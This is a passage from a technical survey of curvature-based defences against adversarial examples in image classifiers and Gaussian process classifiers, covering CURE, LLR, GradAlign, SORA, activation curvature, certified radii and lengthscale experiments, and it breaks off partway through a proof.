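Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues checked for gradient masking in two ways. Running PGD for 40 or 100 steps lowered the WideResNet's robust accuracy only from 41.4% to 41.1%. They also ran SPSA, which doesn't use the network's gradients. Robust accuracy was 44.5% under SPSA, making it a weaker attack than PGD, as expected if the gradients are sound. PGD and SPSA also reached similar losses on most images.

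Later tests with AutoAttack confirmed most of this robustness. Croce and Hein measured 38.50% accuracy for the WideResNet and 33.70% for the ResNet-18, 2.9 and 2.6 points below the published figures. Nearly all of the WideResNet's drop came from changing the attack's loss. PGD with the cross-entropy loss left 41.72% accuracy, while a version whose loss is unaffected by the scale of the scores left 38.50%. The adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues lost 3.0 points and ended at 44.04%. By comparison, eight of the 49 deterministic models in the study lost more than 30 points.

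CURE therefore does make networks more robust, but less so than adversarial training. A network trained with CURE had a curvature profile very similar to that of a network fine-tuned on adversarial examples, so curvature at the input probably does not explain the whole difference in robustness. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggested that adversarial training may also have higher-order effects, or that they had not found the best values of γ and h.

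### Searching the whole budget for nonlinearity

CURE compares gradients across one fixed step in one direction. Qin and colleagues instead searched the whole budget for the point where the loss departs most from a straight line. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) calls their method local linearity regularization, or LLR. For any allowed change δ, the error of the linear prediction is

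e(δ) = |L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ·∇L(x)|

Gradient steps look for the change δ* with the largest error, and training minimises

L(x) + λ · e(δ*) + μ · |δ*·∇L(x)|

The weights λ and μ control the two penalties. Both penalties are needed because a change δ can raise the loss by at most |δ·∇L(x)| + e(δ), where the first term comes from steepness and the second from bending. On L = x + 2x² with a budget of 0.5, each term is 0.5 at the edge of the budget, so together they raise the loss by 1, just enough to cause an error in the earlier example. CURE penalises only the change in the gradient, so it does not directly limit the first term.

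LLR still runs an attack-like search during training, but with far fewer steps than ordinary adversarial training. A WideResNet trained with LLR on CIFAR-10 had a published robust accuracy of 52.81%, based on an unusually thorough evaluation that used 180 restarts of a PGD variant with 200 iterations each. AutoAttack gave 52.84%. Of the 49 deterministic models that Croce and Hein tested, this was the only one whose published score AutoAttack did not lower.

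LLR scored 14 points higher than CURE, but the two networks have different architectures, and LLR both limits steepness and searches the full budget. We can't tell from the scores alone which difference mattered most. LLR also did not clearly beat adversarial training. Rice and colleagues (2020) adversarially trained a larger WideResNet, stopped training before its robustness on new images declined, and reached 53.42% under AutoAttack.

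### The sudden collapse of one-step training

Adversarial training with PGD is slow because every update of the network needs several attack steps. Training on FGSM examples needs only one, but it can fail suddenly, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy under PGD then falls to nearly zero, often within a single pass through the data, while accuracy under FGSM rises and may exceed accuracy on unmodified images.

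A simple curve shows how FGSM can miss a high loss that PGD can find. Let s be the fraction of the allowed perturbation applied along the FGSM direction, and suppose the loss is 4s(1 − s). The loss is 0 at the original image, rises to 1 halfway, and returns to 0 at the full step. FGSM always takes the full step, where the loss is 0, so training on FGSM examples has no loss left to reduce. PGD can stop halfway, where the loss is 1.

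In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in a network trained on FGSM examples with a fixed budget of 8/255. Its accuracy dropped sharply when they moved images by 2/255 in the FGSM direction but stayed high at 6/255. The network had learned to resist changes of particular sizes instead of every change within the budget.

The curve in this example bends downward. In the quadratic bound, downward bending makes evasion harder, but during one-step training it is harmful because it causes the attack that generates the training examples to miss the dangerous points. A penalty that prevents the collapse must therefore respond to bending in both directions. CURE does this by squaring the eigenvalues, and LLR by using the absolute error.

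GradAlign, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion introduced in 2020, penalises changes in the direction of the gradient. It adds a small random change η to the image and raises the cosine similarity

cos(∇L(x), ∇L(x + η))

Teymourian and colleagues worked out what such a cosine measures. For a small step of size α in direction v, with gradient g at the start,

1 − cos ≈ (α²/2) · ‖(Hv)⊥‖² / ‖g‖²

where (Hv)⊥ is the part of Hv perpendicular to the gradient. The cosine does not register bending that only lengthens or shortens the gradient. On L = x + 2x², the gradient grows from 1 to 3 without changing direction, so the cosine stays at 1. On 4s(1 − s), the gradient reverses halfway and the cosine drops to −1. GradAlign is thus better suited to preventing this kind of collapse than to limiting curvature in general.

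ELLE, from Rocamora and colleagues (2024), encourages a linear loss with less computation. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* compares both methods on CIFAR-10, using the ELLE-A version of ELLE, ResNet-18, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and AutoAttack.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with random starts | 84.32% | 43.34% | 0.86 hours |
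| ELLE-A | 82.14% | 43.52% | 0.97 hours |
| N-FGSM (one step with stronger noise) | 81.21% | 45.17% | 0.58 hours |
| GradAlign | 82.93% | 45.75% | 3.02 hours |
| PGD, ten steps | 81.53% | 48.33% | 2.34 hours |

GradAlign took longer than the ten-step training it was meant to replace, and it was less robust. N-FGSM came within a point of GradAlign in about a fifth of the time, using noise instead of a linearity penalty. But the table understates the value of preventing collapse, because the experiment kept each network's best checkpoint on a validation set. A network that collapsed late in training could still be judged by a good earlier version.

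### Letting curvature set the attack's step size

SORA uses curvature, without penalising it, to choose how far the one-step attack moves during training, so that the attack does not overshoot the peak of the loss.

Let g be the gradient at the start and p its sign. Along p, the initial slope is p·g, which equals ‖g‖₁. After a trial step of size α₀ the gradient is g′ and the slope is p·g′. If the loss is quadratic along this line, the slope changes at a constant rate, and it reaches zero at

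α* = α₀ / (1 − p·g′/‖g‖₁)

For the function 4s(1 − s), the slope is 4 at the start and 2 after a step of 0.25. The formula gives 0.25/(1 − 0.5) = 0.5, where the function peaks. If the slope does not fall, the attack takes the largest step allowed, which is twice the budget. SORA then draws a separate random step between 0 and α* for each pixel value.

The calculation takes almost no extra compute, because training already computes both gradients and SORA uses a running average of the slope ratio from earlier batches to set the next step. Like CURE's direction, the rule is specific to ℓ∞, since it assumes the attack moves along the sign of the gradient.

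Teymourian and colleagues also proposed the cosine between the two gradients as an early warning. In one FGSM training run, this cosine began to fall about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated. The GradAlign cosine began to fall at about the same time, but it requires extra gradient computations.

SORA's clearest advantage was on PathMNIST, a collection of medical images. At a budget of 8/255, it kept 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack, while N-FGSM and AAER, another one-step method, each kept less than 2%. On ImageNet-100, which has 100 classes of photographs, the gap was much smaller, with SORA at 18.56%, AAER at 17.18% and N-FGSM at 15.52%. In a separate test on PathMNIST, removing the step-size rule cut accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.56% to 17.23%.

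On CIFAR-10, SORA used the largest allowed step for almost all of training, so its curvature rule had little effect. Testing only on this usual benchmark can therefore hide the benefit of adapting to curvature. Teymourian and colleagues used the same SORA settings for every dataset and gave each competing method the best configuration from earlier work. A further search found no settings that let the competing methods do well on both PathMNIST and CIFAR-10, which eases the concern that the earlier configurations put them at a disadvantage on PathMNIST.

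### A quadratic bound on the class scores

*Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* puts a different kind of curvature to use. Its bound, QUB, is quadratic in the network's raw class scores, f(x), and not in the input. If an attack changes the scores by Δ = f(x + δ) − f(x), then

L(f(x + δ)) ≤ L(f(x)) + Δ·∇L(f(x)) + ¼‖Δ‖²

where the gradient is with respect to the scores. The factor ¼ arises because the Hessian of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the scores never has a norm above ½, whatever the network. Training cannot lower this limit, but it can make the scores move less under attack.

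For example, suppose a two-class network gives the true class a score of 2 and the other class 0, for a loss of 0.13. An attack changes the scores to 0 and 1, which raises the loss to 1.31. The bound is 1.73. Minimising the bound penalises the change in scores more heavily than minimising the loss alone would, which can reduce accuracy on unmodified images.

Replacing the usual loss with the QUB bound raised AutoAttack accuracy from 45.75% to 47.33% for GradAlign, from 43.52% to 45.51% for ELLE-A and from 48.33% to 49.91% for ten-step PGD training. Clean accuracy fell in all three cases, by 4.5 points for ELLE-A. With FGSM and random starts, the bound lowered robustness from 43.34% to 38.48%. The paper attributes this to poor training examples, since smoothing the loss around a badly chosen perturbation may not protect against the dangerous ones. Networks trained with QUB also have smaller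 input-Hessian eigenvalues, but this is a side effect, since no term in the loss measures them directly.

### Changing the activation function

The activation function is the nonlinear step that each neuron applies to its input, so a designer can also try to control curvature before training starts. Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021), in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, derived the connection for a two-layer network with output w₂·σ(W₁x), where σ is the activation function. The input Hessian of the output is

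W₁ᵀ · diag(σ″(W₁x) ⊙ w₂) · W₁

where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. If σ″ doubles everywhere and the weights stay fixed, the Hessian doubles as well. They also found larger input-Hessian eigenvalues in adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks whose activations had more curvature.

They then compared activation functions under adversarial training on CIFAR-10, measuring robust accuracy against 20 steps of PGD with five restarts and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. ReLU has a kink at zero, so its second derivative has no finite maximum.

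| Activation | Largest σ″ | Robust accuracy, training images | Test images, end of training | Test images, best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | none (kink) | 82.46% | 49.25% | 51.06% |
| LiSHT | 2.0 | 92.27% | 47.21% | 50.31% |
| GELU | 0.8 | 65.45% | 49.31% | 50.15% |
| SiLU | 0.5 | 56.15% | 48.91% | 49.41% |

The gap between training and test accuracy is 45 points with LiSHT and 7 with SiLU, mostly because SiLU is less accurate on the training images rather than more accurate on the test images. Low curvature prevented robust overfitting, in which further training improves robustness on the training images but harms it on new ones. Stopping training early achieved much the same result. On CIFAR-100, a harder version of the dataset with 100 classes, SiLU finished at 24.29% and ReLU at 18.81%, but their best checkpoints were almost equal, at 25.82% and 25.91%.

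*Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, a 2026 preprint by Yu, Su and Zhu, finds that robustness is highest at intermediate activation curvature. They used three families of smooth activations in which the peak of the second derivative, σ″, can be adjusted. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 50 settings per family, using DAJAT, an adversarial training method with added data augmentation. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose until the peak σ″ reached about 4, was highest between 4 and 10, and then declined. The same pattern appeared with a WideResNet, two other training methods and CIFAR-100.

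The two studies conflict less than they seem to. All the smooth activations in the 2021 study have curvature below the range that the 2026 study recommends. Among these activations, the best-checkpoint accuracy in the table rises with curvature, from 49.41% for SiLU to 50.31% for LiSHT, as the 2026 study would predict. The differences are small, and neither study's results support making σ″ as low as possible.

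With a peak σ″ of 7, the best of the three families reached 54.79%, compared with 51.69% for GELU, 51.37% for ReLU and 48.08% for Swish (also called SiLU). Yu and colleagues trained each setting only once, so small differences may be noise. The ReLU baseline may also be weak, since RobustBench lists a ResNet-18 trained with DAJAT at 52.48%. The gain over that network is 2.3 points, compared with 3.4 over the ReLU baseline.

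The explanation for the best range is less well supported than the pattern itself. Yu and colleagues argue that too little curvature makes the network nearly linear and unable to learn complicated functions, while too much makes the loss sharper. But they measured sharpness with respect to the network's weights, which can be very different from curvature with respect to the input. For a one-weight model with loss ½(wx − y)², the second derivative is w² with respect to the input and x² with respect to the weight. If w = 10 and x = 0.1, the input curvature is 100 and the weight curvature is 0.01. They also measured sharpness on normally trained networks, whereas the robustness results came from adversarially trained ones.

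Adjusting σ″ also does not change which functions the network can represent. In each of the three families, σ_α(z) = σ₁(αz)/α, where α controls the peak of σ″. A network with α = 1 can therefore compute the same function as one with α = 7 if each neuron's incoming weights and biases are seven times larger and its outgoing weights seven times smaller. W₁ appears twice in the input Hessian, so larger first-layer weights can restore the curvature that a gentler activation removes. The choice of α mainly influences which solution training is likely to find, which may be why its best value has to be determined by experiment.

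### Certificates from a curvature bound

These training methods lower curvature at or near the training images. The evidence that they make a classifier robust comes from failed attacks, which don't prove that an image is safe. A curvature bound can be used to prove this if it holds at every point the attacker could reach.

Let F(x) be the score of the true class minus the score of another class, and let g be its gradient. Suppose that no eigenvalue of F's Hessian is larger than K in absolute value at any point. After a change of ℓ2 length s, F must still be at least

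F(x) − ‖g‖s − ½Ks²

The label therefore cannot switch to the other class as long as

s < 2F(x) / (‖g‖ + √(‖g‖² + 2K·F(x)))

This has the same form as the lower bound on the distance to the boundary, with F(x) in place of the required rise in loss and K in place of the local curvature ν. The earlier bound assumes a quadratic loss, whereas this one is proved without that assumption. With several classes, the radius is the smallest over all the rival classes. Singla and Feizi used this approach to certify robustness in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2020).

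A small enough K is hard to find. In the two-layer network, K can be the product of the largest |σ″|, the largest entry of |w₂|, and the square of the greatest factor by which W₁ can stretch an input. Halving the first-layer weights divides this K by four. A ReLU network has no finite K because its slope jumps at each kink. Smooth activations with low curvature therefore make it easier to find a small K, even if they do little for measured robust accuracy.

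A curvature bound that covers every possible input is usually much larger than the curvature near one image. Suppose F(x) and ‖g‖ are both 1. If K is 4, the certified radius is 0.5, but if the best bound we can prove is K = 400, the radius shrinks to 0.07, even though the network may be just as robust. Adding layers makes the problem worse because the bounds for separate layers combine. The certified radius is also measured in ℓ2, so it covers only a much smaller change per pixel in ℓ∞.

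Other certification methods have also reduced accuracy on unmodified CIFAR-10 images. For example, RobustBench includes a small network with a guaranteed robust accuracy of 32.24% at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Its measured accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so the guarantee is almost exact, but the network classifies only 44.73% of unmodified images correctly.

### Where curvature methods stand now

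The next table compares these defences with others, using an April 2026 copy of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking for ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255. RobustBench lists CURE's architecture as ResNet-18, but the accuracies it reports match those of the WideResNet in the original paper and in Croce and Hein's tests.

| Method | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CURE | WideResNet-28-10 | 83.11% | 38.50% |
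| GradAlign | PreActResNet-18 | 79.84% | 43.93% |
| Adversarial training, Mądry and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| LLR | WideResNet-40-8 | 86.28% | 52.84% |
| Adversarial training, stopped early | WideResNet-34-20 | 85.34% | 53.42% |
| Best entry without extra or synthetic images | WideResNet-34-20 | 86.10% | 58.09% |
| Best entry overall | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

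CURE ranks 87th of 99 entries, GradAlign 80th and LLR 69th. The best network is 21 points more robust than LLR, but it is much larger and was trained on an additional 300 million synthetic images. The top five entries all used at least 50 million such images or built on a network that did.

Network size alone does not explain CURE's low score, because another network with the same WideResNet-28-10 architecture reached 67.73%, 29 points more than CURE. That network was trained with a newer loss and 20 million synthetic images. Among networks trained without extra or synthetic images, LLR is about five points behind the best.

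The recent work adds curvature control to adversarial training instead of using it as a substitute. QUB added 1.6 points to ten-step PGD training, and the tuned activation added two or three points to DAJAT. SORA's rule mattered most where one-step training would otherwise have collapsed. In all three cases, an ℓ∞ attack supplied the training examples.

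## The Gaussian process experiment: setting curvature with the lengthscale

Flattening a network also changes several of its other properties. In a Gaussian process, however, the designer can fix the lengthscale in advance, and this one number largely determines how steep and how local the classifier is. Grosse and colleagues used it to build a steep and a flat classifier for the same task, then tested both on the same adversarial examples.

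### How a Gaussian process classifies

A Gaussian process measures the similarity between a new input and each training point with a function called the kernel. The most common choice, and the one in this study, is the RBF kernel:

k(x, x′) = exp(−d²/2l²)

Here d is the Euclidean distance between the two inputs and l is the lengthscale. Identical inputs have a similarity of 1, which falls to 0.61 at a distance of l and to 0.01 at 3l, so a longer lengthscale extends each training point's reach. (The preprint of the study prints l in the numerator, which would reverse this effect and contradict its own text.)

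The similarities between all pairs of training points form the covariance matrix K. If y lists the training labels, −1 for one class and +1 for the other, the output for a new input x is

m(x) = α₁k(x₁, x) + … + αₙk(xₙ, x), where α = K⁻¹y

This output is called the predictive mean, and its sign gives the class. It is a weighted sum of the training labels in which nearby points count most. Multiplying by K⁻¹ corrects for overlap, so two nearly identical training points don't count twice.

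Suppose there are two training points on a line, one at −1 with label −1 and one at +1 with label +1. With l = 2, their similarity is exp(−0.5), or 0.61, and the weights α are −2.54 and +2.54. At x = 5, the similarities to the two points are 0.011 and 0.135, so the output is 2.54 × (0.135 − 0.011), or about 0.32. With l = 0.3, the two points have almost no similarity, the weights are −1 and +1, and the output at x = 5 is almost 0.

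| Input x | Output for l = 2 | Output for l = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 1.20 | 0.000 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.000 |

The flat model labels x = 5 as +1 although no training point is near it, and its output peaks near x = 2, outside the range of the training data. The steep model makes no meaningful prediction at x = 5, so it can reject the input.

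The short-lengthscale model is steep only near its training points. Its greatest slope is 2.0, compared with 1.1 for the flat model, but halfway between the two points its slope is 0.09, while the flat model's is still 1.1. Both models put the boundary at 0, so without rejection, an attacker who starts at +1 has to travel the same distance whatever the lengthscale.

For classification, another function converts the output into a probability, with 0 becoming 0.5. The exact calculation has no closed-form solution, so Grosse and colleagues used the Laplace approximation, which replaces the unknown distribution with a Gaussian centred on its peak. A Gaussian process also gives a variance, which is low near the training data and rises to a maximum far from them.

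Practitioners usually pick the lengthscale that best fits the data, but they can also set it before training and then fit everything else. A neural network has no single equivalent setting, because its slope and curvature depend on all its weights together.

### Eight tasks with two lengthscales each

Grosse and colleagues used eight two-class tasks from six datasets. Two of the datasets, Hidost (PDF files) and Drebin (Android apps), contain malware. According to the preprint, they chose the lengthscales by training classifiers at several hundred values between 0 and 151 and picking two per task with similar accuracy.

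| Task | Training points | Short l | Long l | Accuracy, short l | Accuracy, long l |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidost | 500 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 98.4% | 99.6% |
| Drebin | 750 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 94% | 94.8% |
| Spam | 500 | 0.3 | 5 | 91.7% | 90.2% |
| Forged banknotes | 500 | 0.3 | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| MNIST, 9 or 1 | 500 | 1 | 8 | 98.3% | 99.5% |
| MNIST, 3 or 8 | 500 | 1 | 8 | 93.4% | 97.1% |
| SVHN, 9 or 1 | 1,500 | 8 | 16 | 88.5% | 87.6% |
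| SVHN, 1 or 0 | 1,500 | 8 | 16 | 88.7% | 88.7% |

The long lengthscale is twice the short one on SVHN but almost 17 times as large on spam, so the eight comparisons do not test equal changes in steepness.

The attacker could change every feature but did not know the training data or the type of classifier. Grosse and colleagues therefore created the adversarial examples on other models and transferred them to the target classifier. These models were neural networks, a linear support vector machine (SVM), which separates the classes with the widest possible margin, and a substitute Gaussian process. The attacks included FGSM-style single steps with ε from 0.001 to 0.4, JSMA and related attacks that change a few features, and Carlini and Wagner's optimized attacks for ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

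### Which attacks each lengthscale withstood

The classifier with the short lengthscale generally classified more of the adversarial examples correctly, with its clearest advantage against single-step attacks with ε above 0.01. Grosse and colleagues had expected the long lengthscale to do better, since a flatter function needs a larger input change to produce the same change in output. The long lengthscale did do better against optimized attacks such as Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack, and in some cases against the multi-step attacks that change a few features.

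The preprint illustrates an explanation with two interlocking crescents of points in the plane, classified at two lengthscales that differ by a factor of 12. The long lengthscale produces confident labels in empty regions, so a single large step can carry a point past the other class's data and still give it that class's label. The short lengthscale produces an uneven boundary that a small, well-aimed change can cross in many places. The attacks in this illustration are hypothetical, not measured.

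The direction of the result is somewhat uncertain because the figure's caption contradicts the text. According to the text, values above zero mean the short lengthscale classified more examples correctly, but according to the caption, they favour the long one. The preprint has the same contradiction. The conference poster reports that optimized attacks work less well on low curvature, but its conclusion box states the opposite. The caption is probably wrong, since the published paper's introduction, results and conclusion agree. If the text is wrong instead, each lengthscale still has a weakness, but the two weaknesses are swapped.

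### What rejection added

Grosse and colleagues then let the classifiers reject any input whose output was 0. This made no difference with a long lengthscale. With a short one, it helped or had no effect, except in two cases on Hidost, where the forced label had happened to favour the larger class. Rejection also eliminated many of the cases in which the long lengthscale had done better.

Rejection can help in the two-point example. Suppose the classifier rejects any input whose output is between −0.1 and 0.1. An attacker starting at +1 must then move the input 1.09 to have it accepted as the other class when l = 2, and 1.36 when l = 0.3. But the model with the shorter lengthscale also rejects every input more than 0.64 from both training points.

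On Drebin, rejection cut the short-lengthscale model's accuracy on unmodified apps from 94% to 54.4%. If features are coded as 0 or 1, two apps that differ in ten features have a similarity of only exp(−20) at l = 0.5, so an ordinary new app can easily look unlike anything in the training data.

Grosse and colleagues concluded that only steep classifiers benefit from rejection, but their rejection rule almost guarantees this result, because a flat model's output is rarely 0. The flat model in the example outputs 0.32 at x = 5, but its variance there is 0.97 out of a maximum of 1, so a rule based on variance would probably reject that input.

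Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues (2017) had earlier tried a rule of this kind in *How Wrong Am I?*, rejecting inputs whose output or variance lay outside the range that covers 95% of ordinary data. On spam, the rule caught all the single-step examples made on a neural network with ε = 0.2, but none of the optimized ℓ2 examples made on the same type of network. Large steps move an input into a region unlike the ordinary data, where it is easy to detect, but a small optimized change does not.

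### Leaking the data or the lengthscale

Grosse and colleagues found a similar trade-off between two attacks on confidentiality. In one, membership inference, the attacker tries to determine which examples a model was trained on. They told the attacker which of a large share of the points were in the training data, trained a random forest (a collection of decision trees) on the Gaussian process's outputs, and tested it on 50 other points.

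Short lengthscales generally leaked more, because each training point visibly changes the function around it. When the attacker saw only the probability output, long lengthscales protected every task except the two malware ones, where the short lengthscale was safer. Grosse and colleagues attributed this exception to the many zeros in the malware data. With a sparse Gaussian process, which replaces the training points with a smaller set of summary points, the attack on malware performed close to guessing in nearly every setting.

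The second attack tries to recover the lengthscale. The attacker trains 50 Gaussian processes, with lengthscales from half the true value to one and a half times it, and looks for the one whose outputs best match the target's. This works when the attacker has the target's training data. With less knowledge of the data, the estimates were mostly inaccurate for short lengthscales but reasonable for long ones, such as 17.28 for a true value of 16. (The paper gives the error as 0.6% to 0.8% of the lengthscale, but its own figures work out at 8%.) A long lengthscale tends to hide the training data better than a short one, but is easier to recover.

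The results on identifying the kernel show how much such findings depend on the attack. In the preprint, Grosse and colleagues compared the target's outputs with those of models that used various kernels, and concluded that an attacker could not identify the kernel. For the published version, they queried the target with inputs made entirely of zeros or ones. With an RBF kernel, the output returns to 0.5 far from the training data, which identifies the kernel. With a second test for the other kernels, the attack succeeded in most cases at both lengthscales.

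### A shift between norms or between attacks?

The published paper concludes that making a Gaussian process robust to one attack lets "a different norm or attack algorithm" succeed. Success with a different norm means something very different from success with a different algorithm. If a classifier withstands every ℓ∞ change up to a given budget but is fooled by small ℓ2 changes, it has traded one kind of robustness for another. If it withstands a single ℓ∞ step but is fooled by a better search within the same ℓ∞ budget, it was never robust to changes of that size, and the first attack failed to find one that worked.

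The experiment cannot separate these explanations because the attacks differed in method, norm and size all at once. Those that favoured the short lengthscale were single-step, measured in ℓ∞, and large, while the main attack that favoured the long one was optimized, measured in ℓ2, and as small as the search could make it.

The size of the perturbations alone could account for much of the difference. On MNIST, changing all 784 pixels by 0.1 moves an image by 2.8 in ℓ2 distance, and changing them by 0.4 moves it by 11.2, before any clipping to valid pixel values.

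| Step per pixel | Similarity to the original, l = 1 | Similarity to the original, l = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.94 |
| 0.4 | about 10⁻²⁷ | 0.38 |

At l = 1, the larger step moves the image so far from the training data that its kernel value with every training image is almost zero. The kernel falls so fast that the nearest training image dominates the remaining sum, so the classifier behaves much like a nearest-neighbour classifier. Its success against large steps may be weak evidence of how it responds to smaller ℓ∞ changes.

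*How Wrong Am I?* compares two versions of Carlini and Wagner's attack, one using the ℓ2 norm and the other ℓ∞. Grosse and colleagues used both to make adversarial examples on a neural network, then tested the examples on several classifiers. The table gives the accuracy of four of the classifiers at telling 3s from 8s.

| Target classifier | ℓ2 version | ℓ∞ version |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 54.4% | 95.8% |
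| Linear SVM | 53.2% | 96.6% |
| SVM with an RBF kernel | 59.4% | 97.2% |
| Neural network | 47.4% | 98.8% |

They suggested that the Gaussian process might be especially vulnerable to ℓ2 attacks because its kernel measures distance in ℓ2. The linear SVM and the neural network, in the other rows, show the same gap without such a kernel, which is evidence against this explanation. The ℓ∞ examples hardly fooled any of the models, so they may have been too weak to transfer. The pattern also doesn't hold for 9s and 1s, where ℓ2 examples from the same kind of network left the Gaussian process at 99.8% accuracy.

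Transferring the attacks also meant that neither classifier faced an attack designed for it. An example made to fool another model fools the Gaussian process only if both models err in the same place. Grosse and colleagues chose this method so that no attack would favour one lengthscale.

### Attacks fitted to the Gaussian process

An attacker who knows the Gaussian process can compute its gradient exactly. The contribution of one training point to the slope along feature i is

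α · k(x, x*) · (xᵢ − x*ᵢ)/l²

where x is the training point, α its weight and x* the input under attack. Grosse and colleagues used this gradient to build GPFGS, a version of FGSM for Gaussian processes. At ε = 0.1 it left their MNIST classifier for 3s and 8s with 92.6% accuracy, while FGSM cut a neural network to 3.6% on the same task.

An optimized attack soon challenged this apparent robustness. In *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018) searched for the smallest ℓ2 change that makes a Gaussian process confidently wrong without increasing its uncertainty. The attack always caused a misclassification on spam and on image tasks from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures. Confidence was often around 0.948, just below the 0.95 target. Because the model is no more uncertain about these examples than about the originals,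 a rejection rule based on variance would accept them too. The attack had no fixed limit on the size of the change, so its perfect success rate shows that such changes exist but not that they are always small.

*Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes* (Patanè, Blaas and colleagues, 2021) showed directly that GPFGS can miss adversarial examples. Their method takes the box of all allowed ℓ∞ changes, computes upper and lower limits on the classifier's probability within it, and keeps splitting the box into smaller ones until the limits nearly meet. It found adversarial examples for all four inputs they selected. GPFGS found none for two of them and underestimated the worst case for a third. In one of the failures, the gradient at the input pointed away from the boundary, so a single step of any size would have failed. Both methods used the same norm and allowed the same changes,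 and differed only in how well they searched.

They also compared two ways of approximating the classifier's output distribution, the Laplace approximation and expectation propagation. They measured robustness by the gap between the highest and lowest probability within the box. Over 50 test points per dataset, the Laplace approximation gave less robust classifiers, by a factor of about five on two of the four datasets. The lengthscale experiment used the Laplace approximation throughout, so the size of its effects may partly depend on that choice.

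Only one of these studies tests the tuned model itself at more than two lengthscales. In *Adversarial Vulnerability Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification*, Smith, Grosse and colleagues (2019) calculated a lower bound on the number of inputs an attacker must change to turn a confident label into a confident wrong one. They counted an output as confident if it was as extreme as the top or bottom 5% of outputs on the training data, because a fixed threshold would make any classifier look robust once its outputs became small enough. The table gives their results for telling 0s from 1s on MNIST, with four summary points.

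| Lengthscale | Accuracy | Pixels that must change, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 90.5% | 15 |
| 10 | 100% | 76 |
| 21.5 | 100% | 44 |
| 46.4 | 99.0% | 58 |

The shortest lengthscale did worst on both measures, but at longer lengthscales the guarantee fell and then rose again. The guarantees are lower limits, so some of that movement may come from how tight the calculation was. On the banknote data, the shortest lengthscale gave an accurate classifier that was more robust than classifiers with intermediate lengthscales. On spam, no lengthscale guaranteed that an attacker had to change more than one input. The best setting seems to depend on the data, and testing two values per task can't reveal a pattern like this.

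Smith and colleagues also found that JSMA often failed on a Gaussian process, because setting a pixel to its extreme value pushed the image so far from the training data that the output fell back towards 0. When they searched along each pixel's range instead, they produced confident errors by changing only five pixels, on a model for which they had proved that at least three changes were needed. Both attacks are measured by the number of pixels changed, so the difference came from how they searched.

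These results support the attack algorithm as an explanation more than they support the norm. They don't show whether changing the lengthscale also trades robustness in one norm for robustness in another. To find out, one would have to tailor a strong attack to each Gaussian process and norm, then compare the smallest successful changes across many lengthscales.

### Why flattened networks resisted both kinds of attack

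The adversarially fine-tuned network of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did not show this split. It was almost equally robust to a single-step attack and a twenty-step attack. Differences between the experiments probably explain the discrepancy.

Fine-tuning moves the boundary away from the training images as it flattens the loss, but changing the lengthscale need not move the boundary at all, as the two-point example shows. The lengthscale also applies everywhere and in every direction, including the empty regions where a flat Gaussian process still labels inputs with confidence. Fine-tuning, by contrast, concentrates on the directions in which an attack would move each image.

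The tests also differed. The fine-tuned network was tested against attacks made specifically for it, all with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, or about 0.016 per pixel. The Gaussian processes showed their clearest split under steps of up to 0.4, about 25 times larger, which can carry an input past the other class altogether. The network's tests show that its robustness did not depend on the attack algorithm, but because they used only one norm, they cannot show whether flattening left it more vulnerable to sparse changes.

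## The argument that a fixed security guarantee conflicts with learning

Grosse and colleagues supported their lengthscale experiment with a theorem about static guarantees, which are fixed before learning and require every input within a set radius of a training point to get that point's label. They argue that a classifier can meet such a guarantee perfectly only if it learns nothing beyond its stored points, and that generalising makes it vulnerable to evasion. The theorem proves less than this, and other work has combined learning with a guarantee.

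### A classifier that no attacker can fool

The argument starts from a "secure classifier." If a new input lies within a radius ρ of a training point, the classifier returns that point's label. Otherwise it rejects the input.

This is secure if ρ is so small that no ball of radius ρ around a training point contains an input of another class. To get a different label, an attacker has to move the input into a ball around a training point of another class. Under this condition, everything in that ball belongs to that class, so the altered input isn't an adversarial example. For example, a malicious app altered enough to enter a ball around a harmless app would no longer be malicious.

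The result depends mainly on the assumption, because the defender must choose ρ without having learned where the classes meet. The classifier also treats every stored label as correct, so an attacker who inserts one mislabelled point into the training data controls the label assigned throughout a ball around that point.

A Gaussian process behaves like the secure classifier if it rejects inputs that are not similar enough to the training data and if no input has a positive similarity to more than one training point. Grosse and colleagues therefore use a kernel that reaches exactly zero at some distance, which the RBF kernel never does.

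Each training point has a similarity of 1 to itself, so the ban on shared similarity means its similarity to every other training point must be 0. The covariance matrix K is then the identity matrix, and the weight of each training point is its label. At most one training point contributes to the output at any input, so the model stores its training data without combining information from different points.

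### The theorem and its proof

According to the theorem, if K is not the identity, the Gaussian process learns and may label inputs outside all the balls. Grosse and colleagues use ρ for both the radius and the similarity threshold, so the proof below uses τ for the threshold.

1. The process gives an input x′ the positive label only if its output p is above τ, and the negative label only if p is below −τ. Take the positive label first.
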